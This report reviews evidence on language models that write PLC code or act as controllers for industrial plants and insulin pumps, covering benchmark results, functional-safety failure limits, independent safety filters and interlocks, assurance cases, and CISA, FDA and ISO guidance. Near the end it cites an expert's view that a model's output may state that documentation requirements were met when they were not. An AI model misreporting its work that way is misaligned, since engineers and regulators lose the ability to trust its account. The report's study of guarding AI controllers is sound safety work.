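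A task based on an oil refinery shows that running code can reveal mistakes that compiling it misses. A control block should use the value 500 when flow is low and 2,500 when the flow sensor fails, even if flow is also low. SemaPLC's first version compiled without errors but used 2,500 in both cases. A test with low flow revealed the mistake, and the model corrected it. Agents4PLC's version also compiled, but its instructions were in the wrong order, so it would have used 500 if the sensor failed while flow was low.

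Tu and colleagues measured the effect of each check on 65 tasks of this kind, where the code has to fit into an existing project. They ran each program and scored how closely its outputs matched a correct program's, from 0 to 100. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score was 23.1 without any checks. Adding the review raised it to 30.3, adding compilation raised it to 43.7, and adding the test runs raised it to 54.1. Unlike in Alhazmi's study, the checks clearly changed the result, because the model made many mistakes and had the chance to repair them. A score of 54.1 still leaves much of the behaviour wrong or missing, and it excludes the alarm outputs.

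### When correct code meets a plant

A program can satisfy its formal properties and still fail to do the job. Suppose it tells a gripper to close, waits half a second, and then raises the lift. The commands come in the right order, but if the gripper closes too slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for finding such errors. It runs generated programs against simulated machines whose parts take time to respond, and it scores task completion and safety violations separately. The team based the 100 tasks on real industrial programs and tested them under 473 sets of conditions. GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of cases on easy tasks and about the same share on medium ones, but 24.5 per cent on hard tasks, where independent jobs compete for the same equipment.

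Kim and colleagues also adapted four systems that generate and check code, all using GPT-5.5, and compared them with a single unaided attempt by the same model. One of them, AutoPLC, looks up similar code and uses compiler errors for debugging. The table shows the results for hard tasks. Violation rates cover only the cases where the program ran.

| Method | Machine motion: completed / safety violation | Material handling: completed / safety violation |
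|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 22.9% / 73.3% | 28.7% / 34.4% |
| LLM4PLC | 0.0% / 43.8% | 23.8% / 48.4% |
| Agents4PLC | 0.0% / 79.2% | 16.4% / 27.9% |
| AutoPLC | 12.5% / 71.4% | 31.1% / 25.4% |
| SemaPLC | 12.5% / 85.4% | 9.8% / 39.3% |

None of the systems consistently improved on the unaided model. AutoPLC did slightly better on material handling, while all four completed fewer of the motion tasks. The comparison may somewhat understate their performance, since Kim and colleagues had to adapt each system to the new tasks and limit how much computation it could use. But the violation rates are so high that better tuning alone seems unlikely to make these programs fit for unsupervised use.

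In one failure, Agents4PLC wrote a program for handing a workpiece to a receiver, along with the formal properties to check it against. Both required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go. In the plant, the receiver can confirm this only after the gripper lets go, so the machine waits forever. The program passed the check because the model had misunderstood how the sensor worked in the same way both times. If an engineer had written the properties independently, the check might have exposed the mistake. Running the program against a simulated plant exposed it without any formal property, because the workpiece never arrived.

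The simulated machines include response times but not contact forces, and Kim and colleagues haven't compared them with measurements from physical equipment.

### On real equipment

*LLM4PLC* includes a demonstration on a small physical manufacturing testbed from Fischertechnik, a maker of model kits. The demonstration shows that generated code can run on a real controller, but a model factory has none of the hazards of a full-sized one.

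SemaPLC gives the clearest account of industrial use. Most of the team works for the robot maker KUKA or its owner, Midea, and has built the system into KUKA's engineering software. It runs on language models inside the company, so confidential project data stays there. A typical custom project takes about one person-month of PLC programming and debugging, and the average saving in development time was 45 per cent, according to reports from several internal projects. Tu and colleagues don't describe how the projects measured this and give no comparison group.

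The paper also quotes an engineer whose team received an urgent order the day before a holiday and finished the code in one day. The team had not yet used the code at the customer's site when the engineer was quoted. Engineers still test each program for the specific plant and lead the commissioning, when a new machine first runs under supervision. The paper reports the hours saved but not how many faults the engineers found during commissioning, which would be much more informative about safety.

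In KUKA's projects, the language model is used only before the machine starts. The two studies in which a language model supervises a process during operation, one by Alhazmi and one by Li and colleagues, took place entirely in simulation. Alhazmi writes that no published study has measured how much performance this kind of control loses on a real plant.

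## How much evidence a safety-critical use requires

Alhazmi's best model kept the simulated plant running in all 39 of its runs. But industrial safety engineers set a numerical limit on how often a system may fail, and that limit is far lower than 39 runs can demonstrate.

### Failure rates in functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with devices whose correct action prevents harm, such as an interlock that shuts down an overheating reactor. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the field's basic standard, IEC 61508, in the late 1990s. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's safety regulator uses the standard to judge whether a company has reduced a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which English law requires.

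The standard sorts protective functions into safety integrity levels (SILs). The limits below come from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, and from *IEC 62061*, a summary of the related machinery standard by Pilz, another manufacturer.

| Level | Dangerous failures, if the function works continuously or often | The same limit in years | Dangerous failures, if the plant needs the function at most once a year |
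|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 11 | Fewer than 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 114 | Fewer than 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000,000 hours | 1,141 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands |

Pepperl+Fuchs also lists a SIL 4, which is ten times stricter than SIL 3. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone. A valve that shuts for no reason interrupts production, but that isn't a dangerous failure.

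A safety filter that checks every command works continuously, so the hourly limits apply to it. An interlock may wait years for its first emergency, so its limit is a share of the occasions on which the plant needs it. The required share depends on how often that happens:

$$\text{accidents per year} = \text{demands per year} \times \text{probability of failure per demand}.$$

A less reliable controller needs a more reliable interlock. Suppose the owner of a reactor will accept one burst in 5,000 years, and the pressure reaches its limit once in ten years. The owner can then tolerate an interlock that fails on one demand in 500, which is within SIL 2. If a language model takes over and drives the pressure to its limit once a year, the interlock can fail on only one demand in 5,000, which requires SIL 3.

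The hourly figures in Pilz's summary concern random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. Software fails differently because every copy of a faulty program makes the same mistake in the same situation, so IEC 61508 also prescribes how developers must write and document safety software. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Ladkin, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, counts over 50 documentation requirements for such software. Ladkin adds that nobody he knows working on the standard's third edition sees how a deep neural network could meet the software requirements. So even a language model with a very low error rate could not serve as the protective function under this standard.

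IEC 61508 doesn't govern medical devices, so its safety integrity levels (SILs) are only a point of comparison for insulin pumps. LLM-T1D had a failure rate of 1.6 per cent in virtual adults. If that is a share of days, the system failed about once in 1,500 hours, 67 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

### Why the protection has to be independent

The controller itself doesn't necessarily need a SIL. The IEC sets out four conditions for leaving it unrated, which appear in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To…*, a help page from a maker of automation equipment:

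1. The engineer assumes that the controller fails dangerously more often than once in 100,000 hours.
2. The engineer provides adequate evidence that the controller achieves the assumed rate.
3. The engineer identifies every dangerous way in which the controller could reasonably be expected to fail.
4. The controller is separate from, and independent of, every protective system.

A language model could in principle occupy this role. The first condition suits a language model because it stops the engineer from relying on an optimistic failure rate. The third is much easier to meet if the model can choose only from a short list of commands. In Alhazmi's design, an engineer can work out what each permitted action would do at the worst possible moment. If the model writes its own code for the valves, the engineer has no such list to check.

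The water tank example shows why the fourth condition matters. Suppose the controller tries to overfill the tank once every 1,000 hours, and an interlock fails to stop it one time in 100. If the two fail independently, the tank overflows once every 100,000 hours. But suppose a tenth of the controller's errors come from a stuck gauge that the interlock also reads. The interlock never acts in those cases, so the tank overflows once every 10,000 hours from this cause alone. Giving the interlock a separate gauge would help prevent these overflows, but making its electronics more reliable would not.

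Separate hardware isn't always enough, because two programs can be based on the same misunderstanding, as the factory program and its formal properties were in the gripper example. If one model writes both the controller and the filter, an engineer cannot assume their errors are independent.

### What 39 successful runs can show

A system that never fails in a test may still fail later. The usual way to allow for this is to ask how high the true failure rate could be before a perfect record became a one-in-twenty fluke. For 39 runs with failure probability $p$,

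$$(1-p)^{39} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.074 .$$

The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 7.4 per cent per run. In Alhazmi's own comparison with the engineered controller, the two controllers had identical results, but the confidence interval extends to a difference of 9 percentage points in either direction.

The SIL limits are rates per hour, so the next step is to convert runs into hours. Thirty-nine runs of 48 hours make 1,872 simulated hours. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the upper bound is

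$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{1{,}872} \approx 0.0016 \text{ per hour}.$$

That is 1.6 failures per thousand hours, or 160 times the SIL 1 limit. To bring the bound down to that limit by running the system and waiting, an engineer would need about

$$\frac{3}{0.00001} = 300{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

which is 34 years without a failure. A single failure along the way would extend the test to about 54 years. SIL 2 would take ten times as long, and a new version of the model would have to start again, because the old record describes a different controller.

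A simulator can cover those years in less time. At $2.32 per run, the price of Alhazmi's main model, 300,000 simulated hours would cost about $14,500 in model fees. A bigger obstacle than money is that the calculation requires runs to be independent of each other and typical of the plant's normal operation, and these 39 runs are neither.

Each of the 13 scenarios appears three times with different measurement noise, so the repeats share most of what makes the scenario difficult. If the noise never changed the outcome, the test would contain only 13 independent results, and the upper bound would rise from 7.4 to 20.6 per cent. The noise did change the outcome in some runs with other model configurations, so the right figure for this model probably lies between the two. All the runs also use the same simulator, so a mistake in its chemistry would affect every result in the same way.

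The scenarios are also harsher than ordinary operation, because a real plant does not suffer a serious disturbance every two days. But the benchmark includes no unrecoverable emergencies, and Alhazmi used only disturbances and target changes built into the public simulator. A real plant can fail in ways that the simulator's designers did not include.

An engineer who knew how often each kind of disturbance occurs could combine the results properly:

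$$\lambda = \sum_i f_i\, p_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the number of times a year that situation $i$ arises and $p_i$ is the probability that the controller fails in it. If situations like the benchmark's arise ten times a year, and the 7.4 per cent bound applies to each, the bound for the whole year is 0.74 failures. But the benchmark provides no value for $f_i$, and the sum leaves out every situation that nobody thought to test.

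Alhazmi's definition of failure also differs from the standard's because it includes trips, which occur when an interlock works as intended. His failure rate is therefore closer to the rate at which the model places demands on the interlock, and showing that this rate is low enough takes much less evidence. Three years of representative running without a trip (about 550 runs of 48 hours) would be enough to show that the model causes at most one trip a year, compared with the 34 years for SIL 1.

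The interlock needs less running time too, because an engineer can create emergencies on a test bench. If it responds correctly in all of 299 test emergencies, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability of failure per demand is one in 100, the SIL 2 limit. This assumes that the tests resemble real emergencies.

The strict target suits a small filter and an interlock better than the model, because they can be backed by evidence that isn't available for the model. A proof about the filter covers every command the model could propose, including those that would never turn up in 34 years of testing. The code can be short enough for a person to read in full, and manufacturers can estimate how often the gauges and valves fail.

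### An assurance case for the filter

A proof is only part of the evidence. Safety engineers collect the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a broad claim such as "this device is safe" into narrower claims until test results, proofs or records can support each one. The US Food and Drug Administration has suggested that device makers submit such cases.

In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) built a safety assurance case for an artificial pancreas in which a neural network predicts glucose and a conventional algorithm sets the dose. They split the top claim in two: the dosing algorithm is safe if the predictions are accurate, and the predictions are accurate enough. To support the second claim, they examined the training data and checked the network against properties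 of human metabolism.

If a language model replaced that network, the claim about accuracy would have little support. With a safety filter, the safety case doesn't need that claim, because the filter's proof assumes nothing about the model's output. The device maker still needs evidence about the model to show that the treatment works, because the filter can't correct a dose that is safe but ineffective.

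The claims that remain concern the filter and the parts around it. The table lists them for the water tank.

| Part | What the engineer has to show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The 95 cm rule keeps the level at or below 98 cm | The proof, a review by someone who did not write the rule, and the inlet's flow measured at the highest supply pressure |
| Code | The running program follows the rule in the proof | A proof about the running code, or about a translation that demonstrably matches it |
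| Inputs | The gauge is accurate to 1 cm, or the software detects that it is not | Calibration records, tests with deliberate faults, and the gauge's failure rate |
| Fallback | The inlet shuts on command, and also when commands stop arriving | Repeated closing tests, including after a power cut, and the valve's failure rate |
| Independence | Nothing the model writes can change the rule, the gauge reading or the valve | Separate hardware, attempts to break the separation, and a new review after each update |

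The hardware then has to meet the numerical target as a whole. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial control equipment, explains that engineers add the hourly failure rates of all the components in a protective chain. Suppose the gauge fails dangerously 4 times in a million hours, the processor once and the valve 3 times. The total is

$$4 + 1 + 3 = 8 \text{ per million hours},$$

which is below the SIL 1 limit of 10. With a cheaper valve that fails 6 times in a million hours, the total is 11 and the chain misses the target, although every component meets it alone. The language model does not appear in the sum, because the chain has to work whatever the model proposes.

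The sum also leaves out the chance that a rule is wrong. Bagheri and colleagues took their controller requirements from the diabetes literature, and one of them has the controller infuse "additional insulin while the blood glucose level is below a target level". Insulin would lower the glucose further, so this is presumably a slip, and a safe controller would do the opposite. They assumed that medical experts would examine the requirements separately. If nobody did, a filter could follow the rule perfectly and still harm the patient.

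An interlock that works on a different principle from the filter offers some protection against errors in the filter's assumptions. For example, a float switch could shut off the main supply when the water reaches 99 cm. If the forgotten second pipe draws on the same supply, the switch stops that flow too, even though the filter's proof didn't include the pipe.

### What governments and standards bodies accept

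None of the documents described here contains an official procedure for certifying a language model as a safety-critical controller. The most direct official statement on language models in industrial control is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Nine cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical processes. Because AI can hallucinate, the agencies write, "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

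The agencies define "safety" in that sentence narrowly, as functional safety, so the warning applies most clearly to a model that replaces an interlock or a safety filter. They are less categorical about ordinary control, where they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. They also note that problems can escalate before an operator notices them. According to their overview of current practice, companies typically use language models in business systems and simpler predictive models closer to the machinery.

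Alhazmi's design follows this advice only in part, because no person approves the model's actions. The agencies also encourage operators to ask for explanations of AI decisions, but say it is an open question whether current explanation methods are adequate for industrial use. The guidance is voluntary. In its announcement, the US National Security Agency summarizes one of the guidance's main points as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

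The FDA already has guidance on artificial pancreas systems for insulin delivery. Bagheri and colleagues say its most important requirement is that a system not make episodes of high or low glucose more frequent or more severe. LLM-T1D would have trouble meeting that requirement, since virtual patients using it had more catastrophic failures than those on the conventional regime.

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate generative AI, the category that includes language models. It issued a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, but the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy (FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The comment period closed on 19 October, and patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments (Reuter, 3 November 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

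The paper proposes rating risk on two scales, one for where the software falls between giving information and acting by itself, and one for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A language model that sets insulin doses would score high on both. Before such a device reached patients, its maker would test it on benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically. The FDA compares this approach to how physicians train and prove their competence.

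According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would be risky for a device that can kill within hours, unless a filter limited the harm while evidence accumulated. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device even if another company supplied the model, and the FDA wants suggestions for detecting and handling the supplier's updates. A safety filter would make these updates less dangerous, though they could still change how well the treatment works.

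The FDA also acknowledges that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing of a representative sample, in a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. This is less of a problem for a filter that receives a few measurements and a dose, so the FDA's established methods for conventional software suit the filter better than they suit the model.

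Approval of a language-model insulin controller therefore looks distant. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a 2026 briefing for the US Congress, counts about 1,450 authorised devices with AI but apparently none with generative AI. In March 2026 the FDA did give "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, but that status is not permission to sell it. Covington expects that formal policy may take months or years. In its earlier work on AI devices, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later.

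International standards bodies have made more progress on guarding AI systems by conventional means. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a protective function, conventional protective functions around equipment that AI controls, and the use of AI to develop protective functions. A filter and an interlock that guard a language model would count as conventional protective functions.

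A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will build on that report. Ladkin expects it to explain how engineers may use "encapsulated" neural networks in critical systems, and describes it as an attempt to be more rigorous. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a new project in May 2024. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

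Ladkin is equally sceptical about using a language model to write safety software in advance. His quick answer to whether such code could meet the present standards for aircraft, cars or industrial plants is "no", because a model's output may state that the documentation requirements have been met when they have not. This is one expert's opinion from July 2025, but it suggests that companies such as KUKA, whose engineers already test generated code on each machine, would also need people to produce the evidence and take responsibility for it if they wanted to use such code in a protective function.
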